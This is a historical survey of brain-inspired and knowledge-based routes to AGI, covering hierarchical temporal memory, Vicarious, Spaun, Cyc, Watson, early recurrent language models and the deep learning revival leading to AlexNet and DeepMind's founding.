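People learn to predict their surroundings from early childhood, with far less computing power than AIXI would need. Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who had founded the handheld computer company Palm, wanted to build an intelligent machine by working out how the neocortex learns to make these predictions. The neocortex is a sheet about two millimetres thick that makes up most of the human cortex, and people use it to see, speak and plan. Hawkins set out his theory in a popular book, *On Intelligence* (2004), and co-founded Numenta in 2005 to turn it into software.

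### The single-algorithm hypothesis

*Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) traces the central idea to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who proposed that mammals became intelligent by repeating one unit, the cortical column. This is the structure that Blue Brain set out to model. The neocortex has much the same layered structure everywhere, whether a region handles sight, touch or language. Numenta's *Hierarchical Temporal Memory including HTM Cortical Learning Algorithms* (2011) infers from this uniformity that all the regions use a common set of algorithms.

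Experiments on ferrets gave the idea some support. Around 2000, Mriganka Sur's group at MIT redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex, which normally processes sound. It developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the animals could use it to detect light.

If the hypothesis is right, engineers need to find only one algorithm, and it will learn to see or talk depending on its input. They do not have to scan anyone's brain, as whole brain emulation requires, or write thousands of rules by hand. Kurzweil made a similar argument in *How to Create a Mind* (2012), where he estimated that the neocortex contains about 300 million pattern recognisers of roughly 100 neurons each. Demis Hassabis also looked to the brain for ideas, an approach he called "systems neuroscience", but he did not rely on a single cortical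 circuit.

### How hierarchical temporal memory works

Numenta called its technology hierarchical temporal memory (HTM). An HTM region is a sheet of simulated columns, each containing several cells. Take a region with 2,048 columns of 8 cells, which receives a stream of input bits from a sensor. It works as follows:

1. Each column has connections to some of the input bits and counts how many of them are on. The 40 columns with the highest counts become active and suppress the rest. About 2 percent of the columns are therefore active, however many input bits are on.
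2. Each active column strengthens its connections to the bits that are on and weakens its connections to the others. It gradually comes to respond to a combination of bits that often occurs. *HTMRL* (2020), which adapts HTM to learning from rewards, identifies this as Hebbian learning, in which connections grow between things that are active together.
3. Cells also have connections to one another, and through these they learn which patterns tend to come just before their own activity. When enough of the right cells are active, a cell enters a predictive state.
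4. When the next input arrives, the predictive cells in the winning columns become active and the other cells stay off. If a winning column has no predictive cells, all its cells become active, which shows that the input was unexpected.

The last step lets the region distinguish the same input in different contexts. In Numenta's example, "ate" in "I ate a pear" sounds the same as "eight" in "I have eight pears". Both words activate the same columns but different cells within them, so the region can predict a different next word after each. With one active cell in each of 40 columns, the region has 8⁴⁰, or about 10³⁶, ways to represent the same input in different contexts.

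In the full theory, regions form a hierarchy. Low regions learn edges and corners, and higher ones combine these into curves and then into objects such as faces or cars. A new object is easier to learn because the network can reuse parts it has already learned. The patterns in higher regions also change more slowly, much as the name of a song stays the same while its notes change. HTM has no separate training stage and can keep learning as long as data arrive.

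### Why sparse patterns are rarely confused

HTM stores everything as a small set of active cells in a much larger population. Ahmad and Hawkins (2015), in *Properties of Sparse Distributed Representations and their Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory*, worked out why this makes the memory reliable. The number of ways to choose 40 active cells out of 2,048 is

2,048! / (40! × 2,008!) ≈ 2.37 × 10⁸⁴

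Two random patterns are therefore almost certain to differ. But real inputs are noisy, so the system has to accept a match that is less than perfect. Suppose that it accepts any pattern that shares at least 20 of the 40 active cells, which allows noise to change half of them. Two random patterns share on average only 40 × 40/2,048, or about 0.8, cells. To share exactly 20, the second pattern must take 20 of the first pattern's 40 cells and its other 20 from the remaining 2,008. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, the probability of this is

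C(40, 20) × C(2,008, 20) / C(2,048, 40) ≈ (1.4 × 10¹¹ × 4.2 × 10⁴⁷) / (2.37 × 10⁸⁴) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶

Larger overlaps add only about 1 percent to this figure, so the chance of confusing two random patterns is about 1 in 4 × 10²⁵, even with half the cells wrong. If a cell connects to only 20 of the 40 and requires 10 of those to be active, the chance of a false match is still below 1 in 10¹². Small codes are much less reliable. With 4 active cells out of 1,024 and a threshold of 2, the chance of a false match is 1 in 14,587.

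Sparse codes also let a region make several predictions at once by turning on the cells for all of them. Ten random patterns together occupy about 18 percent of the 2,048 cells, and the chance that all 40 cells of an unrelated pattern fall among them is about 1 in 10³⁰. With eighty patterns, the figures rise to about 79 percent and 1 in 10,000. If a region makes too many predictions at once, it can no longer detect unexpected input.

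The calculations assume random patterns, but the inputs that matter for intelligence are not random. In a useful code, two photographs of the same dog should share many cells, and photographs of a dog and a wolf somewhat fewer. The calculations show that HTM can store patterns without mixing them up, but only experiments can show whether it learns the right patterns.

### What Numenta had built

Numenta's main description of the method, published in 2011, includes no test results and acknowledges that the company had implemented only "a small subset" of the theory. The software lacked attention, feedback between regions and any way to act. A single region could predict where a website visitor would click next, a task that hardly needs a hierarchy. Numenta later concentrated on similar problems, such as detecting unusual behaviour in data streams from servers.

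*Pattern Recognition by Hierarchical Temporal Memory* (Maltoni, 2011), a review from the University of Bologna, found that specialists in pattern recognition hardly knew of HTM and that the scientific literature contained only a few studies of it.

### DeSTIN, Vicarious and Spaun

DeSTIN, which Itamar Arel developed at the University of Tennessee, was also a hierarchy of identical units that learned patterns in space and time. Each unit grouped similar inputs and passed probabilities to the unit above, whereas HTM used sets of active cells. *Requirements and Choices in Approaches for AGI* (2014) describes DeSTIN as only loosely inspired by the brain and notes that it added learning from rewards, modelled on the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex. Arel's group tested it on small image-recognition problems. Goertzel hoped to use it for vision in OpenCog, but it never became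 a working part of a general system.

Dileep George, who had helped to develop HTM, left Numenta and co-founded Vicarious in 2010. His recursive cortical network models how images arise. It assumes that objects have outlines and surfaces and stand in front of a background. It reads a distorted letter by searching for the arrangement of outlines that best explains the image. This lets it recognise overlapping letters even if it has learned each one separately. George argued that evolution had built similar assumptions into the cortex, and he called them "scaffolding".

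Vicarious tested the network on CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites used to keep out automated programs, and in 2013 claimed a success rate of 90 percent. Luis von Ahn, who co-invented the CAPTCHA, had already received as many as 50 such claims, according to Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI*. Vicarious published no paper at the time, and Live Science reports that critics asked for one before they would accept the result.

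Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) gives success rates for a single model of 66.6 percent on Google's reCAPTCHA, 64.4 percent on BotDetect, 57.4 percent on Yahoo and 57.1 percent on PayPal. A model tuned to one style could reach 90 percent. All these rates are far above the 1 percent at which a CAPTCHA counts as broken. The network also read text in photographs of real scenes better than deep neural networks did. *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency*, published in *Science* in 2017, reports that the network needed 300 times less training data.

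Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo wanted to show how a brain produces behaviour, whereas Blue Brain and IBM had simulated large numbers of neurons that did nothing recognisable. *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (Eliasmith, Stewart and colleagues, 2012) presented Spaun, a model with 2.5 million simulated neurons. Spaun takes images of 28 by 28 pixels as input and writes its answers with a simulated arm. It performs eight tasks, in any order and without changes to the program: copying a handwritten digit, recognising a digit, choosing among three options with uncertain rewards, repeating a list, counting, answering questions about a list, completing a pattern of symbols, and solving simple puzzles such as "1 2 3; 5 6 7; 3 4 ?".

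To remember a list, Spaun compresses each image into a firing pattern that represents the digit, combines it with a pattern for its position, and adds the result to working memory. When a question mark appears, a model of the basal ganglia reroutes the signals so that the contents of memory control the arm. Like people, Spaun remembers the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. It recognised 94 percent of unfamiliar digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwriting, compared with about 98 percent for people. On puzzles based on one type of intelligence-test question, it scored 88 percent, adjusted for comparison with people, who scored 89 percent.

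Spaun coordinates vision, memory and movement in one system, which HTM could not do. But its designers calculated most of its connections in advance, and connections change through experience only in the reward task. Spaun is therefore good evidence that simulated neurons can carry out several mental functions together, but it reveals little about how a machine could acquire new ones. It also gives little support to the single-algorithm hypothesis, because its designers gave each brain region a different function.

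### Objections from biology and benchmarks

The biological claim was controversial from the start. In 2005 Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reviewed fifty years of research on cortical columns and concluded that the column may have no function. Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean argued in 2014 that the cortex probably uses many different basic operations. Tissue that looks uniform under a microscope may still compute different things, just as similar-looking computer chips can hold different circuits. People also rely on parts of the brain outside the cortex, including the hippocampus to form new memories and the basal ganglia to select actions.

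Even if the cortex uses one algorithm, HTM may not be that algorithm. An HTM region corresponds to one of the cortex's six layers. Numenta admitted to departing from the biological details to make the software faster, though *HTMRL* describes HTM as strictly faithful to biology. Numenta had no independent way to know which details it could safely omit.

A more immediate problem was that these designs scored lower on benchmarks than trained neural networks. Schmidhuber's group reached 99.8 percent on MNIST with a trained network in the same year that Spaun scored 94 percent. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google reported in 2013 that a deep network read the hardest category of reCAPTCHA with 99.8 percent accuracy, although they had far more training data than Vicarious later used. Part of the reason is that Hebbian learning records what occurs together, whereas ordinary network training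 directly reduces errors on the task a benchmark measures.

Neural networks have since given some support to the general idea behind HTM, that one algorithm can learn many skills, because the same training method works for images, sound and text. But researchers found this method without first discovering how a cortical column works.

### Learning from few examples and learning continuously

Supporters of cortical designs reply that benchmarks measure the wrong thing. George's team compared the narrow successes of deep learning to the tunnelling of ants and the navigation of salmon, which are superhuman but reveal little about general intelligence. A child does not need thousands of pictures to recognise a cup. People also keep learning throughout their lives, while a neural network trained on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.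 Leadholm and colleagues argue that an HTM-like system can avoid this because each new experience changes only a few connections.

The reply identifies real weaknesses, but the comparison is not entirely fair. A system with built-in assumptions about outlines and surfaces needs fewer images because its designers have supplied some of what other networks must learn. Those assumptions may not help with language or mathematics. For cortical designs to lead to AGI, the same built-in structure would have to work in every domain, but Vicarious demonstrated it mainly on letters and other simple visual shapes.

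### The Thousand Brains Project and the successors of Vicarious

Hawkins now makes this claim of generality with a revised theory. In HTM, each column learned only a fragment of an object, and a hierarchy was needed to recognise the whole. In the Thousand Brains Theory, which he and his colleagues published in 2019, each column learns complete objects by moving a sensor over them and recording the position of each feature in a coordinate system. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes the first software based on this theory, called Monty after Mountcastle, and attributes all aspects of intelligence to the same mechanism of sensing and moving.

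Monty consists of modules that each receive input from a small sensory patch, such as a fingertip. A module that touches a curved surface might keep both "mug" and "can" as possibilities, along with many orientations of each. It can then move the sensor to where a mug's handle would be and rule out one of the two objects. Modules can share their conclusions by a form of voting, which speeds up recognition. Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty on a standard set of household objects and found that it learned quickly, recognised objects in new positions and kept learning without losing earlier knowledge. They consider it to be at a "nascent stage". The theory also holds that people represent mathematics and society with the same kind of coordinate system that they use for physical objects, but these tests did not examine that claim.

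The work is small by the standards of the AI industry and still at an early stage for a theory of all intelligence. In January 2025 Numenta made the Thousand Brains Project an independent nonprofit with seven full-time employees, and shifted its own focus to improving deep learning. The Thousand Brains Project's *2026/01* (2026) reports that Monty moved a sensor in the real world for the first time during 2025. The project's *2026/04* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the team built a prototype connection to a physics simulator and worked on how Monty represents objects made of other objects.

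Alphabet, Google's parent, bought Vicarious in 2022. George and the research team went to DeepMind, and the robotics business joined Intrinsic, another Alphabet company. George left DeepMind in February 2026 to lead AGI research at Astera, a nonprofit that plans to spend more than $1 billion on brain-inspired AI over ten years. McCaleb (2026), in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, expects existing methods to keep producing remarkable results, but argues that they need too many examples and cannot learn continuously as people do. George will work alongside the neuroscientist Doris Tsao, whose group studies how the brain constructs perception, so that his team can test her findings in software as they appear.

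## Cyc, Watson and learning from text

A machine can learn the shape of a mug by moving a sensor over it, but a general system also needs a great deal of knowledge it can't learn this way, such as that Paris is in France or that people resent being lied to. Around 2010 researchers were trying to supply this knowledge in three ways. Cyc's staff wrote it down as rules, IBM's Watson searched for it in text when asked a question, and statistical language models learned regularities from very large amounts of text.

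### Cyc's handwritten common sense

Douglas Lenat and Mary Shepherd began Cyc in 1984. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples of the facts his team entered, such as that people have to be awake to eat, that one can usually see other people's noses but not their hearts, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Reference books leave these facts out because every reader knows them.

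Lenat wanted machines to learn by reading, but he thought they could not start that way. In the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence," the word "they" means the police. Replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes it mean the demonstrators, although the grammar is the same. A reader needs to know something about police and demonstrators to tell which is meant, and Lenat argued that word statistics could not replace this knowledge. He also held that people and machines learn at the fringe of what they already know, so a program that knows almost nothing can learn very little. He planned to "prime the pump" with a million handwritten rules, after which the program would begin to learn from text in the mid-1990s. He admitted that he and Shepherd had started with little chance of success.

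MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a small inference that Cyc made while looking for insider trading:

1. An organisational chart showed that two people had sat next to each other several years earlier.
2. A rule in Cyc states that people who sit next to each other know each other.
3. Cyc concluded that these two people knew each other, so one could have passed information to the other.

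The rule has exceptions, such as strangers on a train. Cyc therefore treats most of its rules as true only by default and only in certain contexts. The rule about noses, for example, does not apply in total darkness. Lenat's team at first gave every rule a numerical certainty, but nobody knew the right numbers, and dozens of people were making them up. The team replaced the numbers with a procedure that collects arguments for and against a conclusion and compares them.

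By 1995 the team had spent about 100 person-years and entered about a million rules covering 100,000 concepts. Liu's *Cyc* gives later totals of 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. PlanetKR's *Douglas B. Lenat* quotes an obituary with a similar figure, more than 25 million rules. By Liu's figures, each rule cost about $7 on average, and each person added about 60 per working day.

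The cost per rule was therefore low, and money does not explain why Cyc fell short. Lenat had predicted that about a million rules would let the program learn most of the rest on its own. His staff wrote many times that number, and they were still interviewing experts for each new customer in 2016. Lenat could always say that Cyc needed more rules, but he had no independent way to work out how many would be enough.

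Lenat died in August 2023, when his company, Cycorp, was still in business. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, judged that Cyc was neither a success nor a failure. He thought that the biggest problem for academics was that Cyc is proprietary. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests the same reason for Cyc's lukewarm reception outside Cycorp. Liu is harsher, and finds no evidence after 40 years that Cyc has general intelligence. Outsiders can't test the full system, so they can't rule out that it is better than it looks, but Cycorp has given them little reason to think so.

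Lenat's last paper, *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023), argued that language models, which had overtaken Cyc, produce plausible answers that are not necessarily correct. ChatGPT answered that Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during it. Cyc can show every step of its reasoning and the source of each rule, so Lenat and Marcus recommended combining it with language models.

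Answers that people can check are still valuable, but Lenat's older claim about statistics has held up poorly. By 2019, neural language models could resolve about 90 percent of a standard set of sentences like the one about the police. Writers rarely state common sense, but they rely on it in almost everything they write, so a system that predicts text well can pick up much of it indirectly.

### How Watson answered a question

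Watson's developers at IBM gave it encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works instead of trying to write down what it would need to know. They added related passages from the web, though Watson had no web access while playing. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) explains why a database of facts would not have been enough. A sample of 20,000 *Jeopardy!* clues called for 2,500 different types of answer, and Watson could simply look up the answer in a database for fewer than 2 percent of clues.

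*Jeopardy!* also punishes guessing. A wrong answer costs a player as much as a right one earns. On a $1,000 clue, a player who is 80 percent sure gains $600 on average by answering, and one who is 40 percent sure loses $200. Watson therefore needed a reliable estimate of its own chance of being right, and had about three seconds to produce it. It worked as follows:

1. It analysed the clue to find what kind of answer it asked for, and sometimes split it into simpler questions.
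2. It searched its texts and databases and produced several hundred candidate answers. The right answer was among the top 250 for about 85 percent of clues. If the search missed it, no later step could recover it.
3. Quick tests, such as whether a candidate was the right type of thing, reduced the list to about 100.
4. For each remaining candidate, Watson searched again for passages that mentioned it together with words from the clue. More than 50 scoring programs then judged this evidence.
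5. It merged candidates that meant the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe".
6. A statistical model combined the scores into a ranking and a confidence for each answer. The developers had trained it on old clues with known answers, so it had learned how much weight each score deserved for different kinds of question.

One clue read "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", and Watson found the passage "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". A scorer that counts shared words gives Ford and Nixon almost equal scores, because both names occur in the same sentence. A scorer that compares the grammatical structure of the clue and the passage scores Nixon higher, because he is the one pardoned. Other scorers checked geography and dates. For a clue about a tax collector in 1594, a date check could rule out Thoreau, who was born in 1817. No single scorer dominated,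 and Ferrucci and colleagues thought their method of combining scorers mattered more than any one technique.

IBM's previous question-answering system got 13 percent of *Jeopardy!* clues right. By 2010, Watson could attempt 70 percent of the clues and get about 85 percent of those right, or about 60 percent of all clues. Past champions got 85 to 95 percent of the clues they answered right. An early version of Watson took two hours per question on one processor, and IBM cut this to between three and five seconds by dividing the work among 2,500 processor cores.

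Ferrucci (2013) recalls watching Watson defeat two human champions at IBM's laboratory on 14 January 2011, a month before the broadcast. Over the two games, Watson won $77,147, Ken Jennings $24,000 and Brad Rutter $21,600. Watson's speed on the buzzer helped, so the margin exaggerates the difference in knowledge, but Watson still had to find the answers.

### Why AGI researchers called Watson narrow

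Adams and colleagues objected that moving Watson to another field would take reprogramming and hand-scored data. It would need reprogramming because people had designed the pipeline's scorers and sequence of steps for questions with short factual answers. Training determined only the weights of the scores. Watson could not take on a different kind of task by reading about it, even if its library contained a good textbook.

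Watson's mistake on a question about Chicago's airports also fits this design. The category was US cities, but Watson answered "Toronto". It treated the category as evidence that other evidence could outweigh, which is sensible on a show whose category titles are often puns. This was the final question, which players must answer even if they are unsure.

The best evidence that the architecture could do more than play *Jeopardy!* is an experiment in which IBM and Carnegie Mellon University adapted the system to a different question-answering contest in 2008. Its accuracy there rose from about 35 percent to more than 60 percent, better than systems built for that contest. But programmers needed a few weeks to add suitable components, and the new task was still answering factual questions.

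IBM later had trouble applying Watson to other fields. The MD Anderson cancer centre in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson project and shelved it before using it to treat patients. In 2022 IBM sold much of its Watson health business.

### The case for more data

Both Cyc and Watson depended on experts who wrote rules or scoring programs. In 2009 three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, argued in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* that the field should rely less on such experts. They pointed out that the greatest successes in language technology were speech recognition and translation. These tasks are hard, but people do them every day and leave behind transcribed recordings and translated documents, which researchers can train on without paying anyone to label them.

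The language models in such systems were mostly tables of counts. To estimate the chance that "tea" follows "a cup of", a program divides two numbers:

P(tea | a cup of) = count of "a cup of tea" / count of "a cup of"

If the corpus contains "a cup of" a million times and "a cup of tea" 300,000 times, the estimated probability that "tea" comes next is 30 percent. In 2006 Google released counts for sequences of up to five words from a trillion words of web text. Halevy and colleagues reported that simple models with a lot of data invariably beat elaborate models with less. They cited a similar result for a program that filled gaps in pictures, which worked poorly with thousands of photographs to copy from and quite well with millions.

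They also argued that encoding text as logical statements was too expensive. Project Halo had encoded a chemistry textbook this way, and its reasoning was excellent, but the work cost $10,000 per page. At that price, encoding the trillion pages then on the web would cost $10 quadrillion.

Counting word sequences has a limit that more data cannot remove. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10²⁵ possible five-word sequences, and a trillion-word corpus contains at most 10¹² of them. Most possible sequences are nonsense, but many sensible ones are also missing from the corpus, and each extra word of context makes the problem worse. Counts for sequences containing "coffee" also cannot improve predictions about "tea".

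Halevy and colleagues advised researchers to work directly with words, warning that abstract representations with no counterpart in language are hard to learn and tend to lose information. Later developments supported their emphasis on data but not this warning, because neural networks outperformed word-counting methods by learning such representations.

### Recurrent networks that wrote text

A recurrent neural network reads a text one piece at a time and keeps a running summary of it, a list of numbers called the hidden state. Sutskever, Martens and Hinton (2011), in *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the standard version as

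hₜ = tanh(A·xₜ + B·hₜ₋₁ + b) and oₜ = C·hₜ + c

with the letters changed here for simplicity. The input xₜ is the current character, hₜ is the new hidden state, and oₜ is a set of scores that the program converts into a probability for each possible next character. A, B and C are tables of weights, b and c are constants, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. To write text, the program picks a character according to these probabilities, feeds it back in as the next input and repeats.

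Researchers had nearly abandoned these networks because they were hard to train. The training procedure passes each error backwards through every earlier step, and the correction shrinks or grows at each one. If it shrinks by a tenth each time, less than 1/30,000 of it is left after 100 steps, so the network cannot learn from anything that far back. If it grows by a tenth each time, it becomes almost 14,000 times larger after 100 steps, and training becomes unstable.

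In 2010 Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues got useful results anyway with a recurrent network that predicted whole words. When added to a speech recogniser, it reduced errors by about 18 percent on one test compared with a counting model trained on the same text. On a harder test it reduced them by about 5 percent, even though the counting model was trained on much more text.

Sutskever and colleagues trained a network to predict text one character at a time, using a method that accounts for how quickly the error's slope changes. They let the current character determine how the network updated its hidden state. This helps the network learn, for example, that an "i" after the stem of a verb is probably the start of "ing". The network had 4.9 million weights and trained for five days on eight graphics chips, using about 100 megabytes of text.

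Given the opening "The meaning of life is", the network continued with "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction" and soon became incoherent. This was the most intriguing result from fewer than ten attempts. *CSC321 Lecture 9* (Grosse and Srivastava, 2015) reproduces another sample from this line of work, about a man who "was elected President during the Revolutionary War and forgave Opus Paul at Rome".

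The network started with no knowledge of words or grammar. It learned to spell, produced mostly grammatical phrases, and made up plausible words such as "cryptoliation". It could close a bracket that it had opened 30 characters earlier. After "England, Spain, France, Germany," it added "and Massachusetts", which is not a country but shows that it had recognised a list of places. When the researchers scrambled seven words from the middle of a passage in *Anna Karenina*, the network picked the original order out of 5,040 possibilities 34 percent of the time. A good statistical model without a neural network did so 27 percent of the time.

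When used to compress Wikipedia text, the network needed 1.60 bits per character, compared with 1.66 for that statistical model and 1.51 for PAQ, a program that mixes many hand-picked models. Training the network on ten times more text lowered its figure only to 1.55. Sutskever and colleagues took this to mean that a network of that size had already learned most of what it could from the smaller amount, so further progress would need larger networks.

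### A minor subject in discussions of AGI

Little writing from the time presented this work as a route to AGI. Sutskever and colleagues proposed using better text prediction to compress files and help people with disabilities type. They mentioned intelligence in one sentence, which they marked as speculative, citing Hutter's argument for his compression prize. Halevy and colleagues wrote about translation, search and web data. Even in 2013, Sutskever wrote in *Training Recurrent Neural Networks* that researchers rarely used recurrent networks because they thought the networks were too difficult to train.

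AGI researchers also had theoretical reasons not to focus on learning from text. Adams and colleagues required an AGI to "realize a symbol system", and they arranged their milestones around Jean Piaget's stages of child development. In Piaget's scheme, infants learn to perceive and grasp before they acquire language, and deductive logic comes in adolescence. A network that began with text, had no body and contained no explicit symbols did not fit this plan well. Adams and colleagues singled out one language system for discussion, Watson. The main exception among AGI researchers was Hutter, with his compression prize.

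These documents are too few to show that nobody saw the potential. Sutskever and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting that brute force alone might produce much better results with "millions of units and billions of connections". The leading LLMs of 2026 descend from this work, though they use a different network design. Chinchilla, which DeepMind later tested as a compressor, has about 14,000 times as many weights as the 2011 network.

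## Deep learning and the founding of DeepMind

The network that Sutskever and colleagues trained to write text in 2011 was part of a wider revival of neural networks. Researchers had known since the 1980s how to train a network with several layers, but for about twenty years adding more layers usually made their results worse. Between 2006 and 2012 they found ways to train deeper networks, and the field became known as deep learning. DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, combined deep learning with learning from rewards and made AGI its stated goal.

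### How a deep network learns

Training repeats the same few steps many times. A very small network with one input x, one hidden unit h and one output y is enough to show them:

h = max(0, w₁ × x) and y = w₂ × h

Suppose that the input is 2, the right answer is 4, and the weights start at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2.

1. In the forward pass, the program calculates the output. The hidden unit gives 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the output is 2 × 1 = 2.
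2. The program measures the error, here the squared difference from the right answer: (2 − 4)² = 4.
3. It then calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes as each weight increases. It works backwards from the output. The error changes at a rate of 2 × (2 − 4) = −4 as y increases. Increasing w₂ affects y in proportion to h, so the slope for w₂ is −4 × 1 = −4. Increasing w₁ affects h in proportion to x, and h affects y in proportion to w₂, so the slope for w₁ is −4 × 2 × 2 = −16.
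4. It updates the weights by subtracting a small fraction of each slope, here a hundredth. This raises w₂ to 2.04 and w₁ to 0.66.

With the new weights the output is about 2.69, and the error has fallen from 4 to about 1.71. Real programs average the slopes over a batch of examples before each update.

The third step is called backpropagation. The calculation for each layer reuses the results from the layer after it, so finding the slopes for all the weights takes only a few times as long as the forward pass. This makes the method practical even for networks with billions of weights.

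### Why many layers were hard to train

Backpropagation multiplies the slope of the error by a weight and by the slope of a unit's function at each layer. Most networks used the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Its slope is never more than 1/4 and is close to zero for large positive or negative inputs. After ten layers, the sigmoid's slope alone shrinks the correction to less than a millionth of its original size, so the layers nearest the input hardly learn. Recurrent networks have the same problem over long texts. *Synergizing Deep Learning and Full-Waveform Inversion* (2025) credits Sepp Hochreiter with identifying the problem in his 1991 thesis.

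In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues avoided the problem by training one layer at a time. The first layer learned, without labels, a representation of its input that preserved the important information. Its output then became the training data for the second layer, and so on. Finally, they trained the whole network on labelled examples with ordinary backpropagation. Bengio (2012), in *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures*, explains that this gives each layer its own training signal, whereas in ordinary training the only signal comes from the output.

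Layer-by-layer pretraining revived interest in deep networks, but within a few years researchers found that they could often train them without it. Graphics processors, designed for video games, can do thousands of simple calculations at once. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Schmidhuber's group used one to train deep networks on handwritten digits with plain backpropagation, and the networks misclassified only 0.35 percent of the test digits. Many researchers also replaced the sigmoid with the rectifier, max(0, x), the function in the example above. Its slope is exactly 1 for any positive input, so it does not shrink the correction.

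Much larger labelled datasets also became available. ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li's group assembled, has more than 15 million photographs in about 22,000 categories, labelled by people hired online. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton used part of this collection in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). In a prologue to the republished paper, they wrote that many researchers had wrongly concluded that deep networks could not learn from random starting weights. In their view, the networks had mainly lacked labelled data and computing power.

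### Google's network and the YouTube frames

Google tested how much a very large network could learn from unlabelled data. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a nine-layer network on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The network had a billion weights, about a hundred times as many as other large networks of the time. They trained it to reconstruct each image from a code in which few units were active. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores.

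The researchers then looked for individual units that responded to faces. They used 37,000 test images, about a third of which showed faces, so a program that always answered "no face" would be right 64.8 percent of the time. The best unit was right 81.7 percent of the time, compared with 67.0 percent for the best unit before training. When the researchers removed images with detectable faces from the training data, the best unit's score fell to 72.5 percent, so the network had learned the pattern from the faces in the videos. Other units responded to human bodies and cat faces, with accuracies of about 77 and 75 percent.

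The cat unit made the experiment famous, but it was only about ten percentage points better than always answering "no". The researchers also used labels to choose the best unit and its threshold, and they did so on the same images they used to report its accuracy. The experiment did show that a network can form a category without labels, though in a weak form.

Le and colleagues also trained the network further on labelled ImageNet photographs. It then classified 15.8 percent of images correctly across 22,000 categories, compared with 9.3 percent for the best earlier system. Without the unsupervised stage it still reached 13.6 percent, so about two thirds of the improvement came from training a large network on labelled images. On an older version of ImageNet with fewer images, the network beat the earlier record only with the unsupervised stage. This suggested that such pretraining mattered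 less as labelled data became more plentiful.

### AlexNet

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton did not use unsupervised pretraining. Their network, now known as AlexNet, competed in the 2012 ImageNet contest. Programs in the contest trained on 1.2 million photographs and then had to recognise objects from 1,000 categories. AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million weights, far fewer than Google's network, and trained in five to six days on two gaming graphics cards.

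AlexNet is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and uses the same weights at every position. An edge looks much the same anywhere in a photograph, so the network does not have to learn to detect it separately in each place. The first layer has 290,400 units, each connected to a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, or 363 numbers. This layer would need about 105 million weights if every unit had its own, but it needs only about 35,000 because the units share 96 filters.

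Even so, a network with 60 million weights could memorise much of the training data without learning anything that applied to new photographs. The researchers produced many more training examples by cropping and mirroring the photographs. They also used dropout, which randomly switches off half the units in certain layers for each example. Because a unit then cannot rely on particular other units being active, it has to learn something that is useful in combination with many different sets of units.

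The contest counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among a program's five guesses. In ImageNet's official results, AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3 percent and the runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2 percent. AlexNet's best entry used extra training images, but an entry using only the supplied images had an error rate of 16.4 percent. Both entries averaged the predictions of several networks. A single network trained on the supplied images had an error rate of 18.2 percent, so neither extra data nor averaging can explain most of the lead.

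The other teams designed descriptions of edges, textures and colours by hand and trained a classifier to use them. The Tokyo team and its two closest rivals finished within one percentage point of each other, which suggests that this approach was reaching its limits. AlexNet instead learned its own features from the pixels. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that most computer vision researchers had thought this could not work for natural photographs, but switched to deep networks within a year or two.

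### Hassabis's talk in 2010

Deep learning researchers were mostly trying to improve programs for vision and speech, but Demis Hassabis wanted to build AGI. He had been a chess prodigy and a video game designer before taking a doctorate in neuroscience. On 14 August 2010, he presented his approach at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. According to SPE's account, he hesitated before saying "AGI" on stage.

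He placed his approach between copying the brain in detail, as the emulation researchers hoped to do, and ignoring it, as most designers of symbolic systems did. In an interview two days before the talk, *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (Kurzweil Library, 2010), he called it crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint, but thought projects such as Blue Brain were at least 50 years from producing AGI. He was interested in "systems neuroscience", by which he meant the algorithms the brain uses rather than the details of neurons and synapses. Engineers could then implement the same algorithms differently in silicon.

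He thought the greatest gap was between perception and concepts. Researchers had reasonable models of how the brain recognises images, such as Tomaso Poggio's HMAX at MIT, but no good algorithm for learning a concept such as "city" from perception. He hoped to find one by studying the brain with scanners and single-cell recordings.

This position appeals to engineers because it avoids modelling millions of biological details that may not matter. But someone still has to work out which details do matter, a problem Numenta had also faced. Hassabis was less exposed to it because he did not commit to one theory of the cortex and was willing to use machine learning methods that worked.

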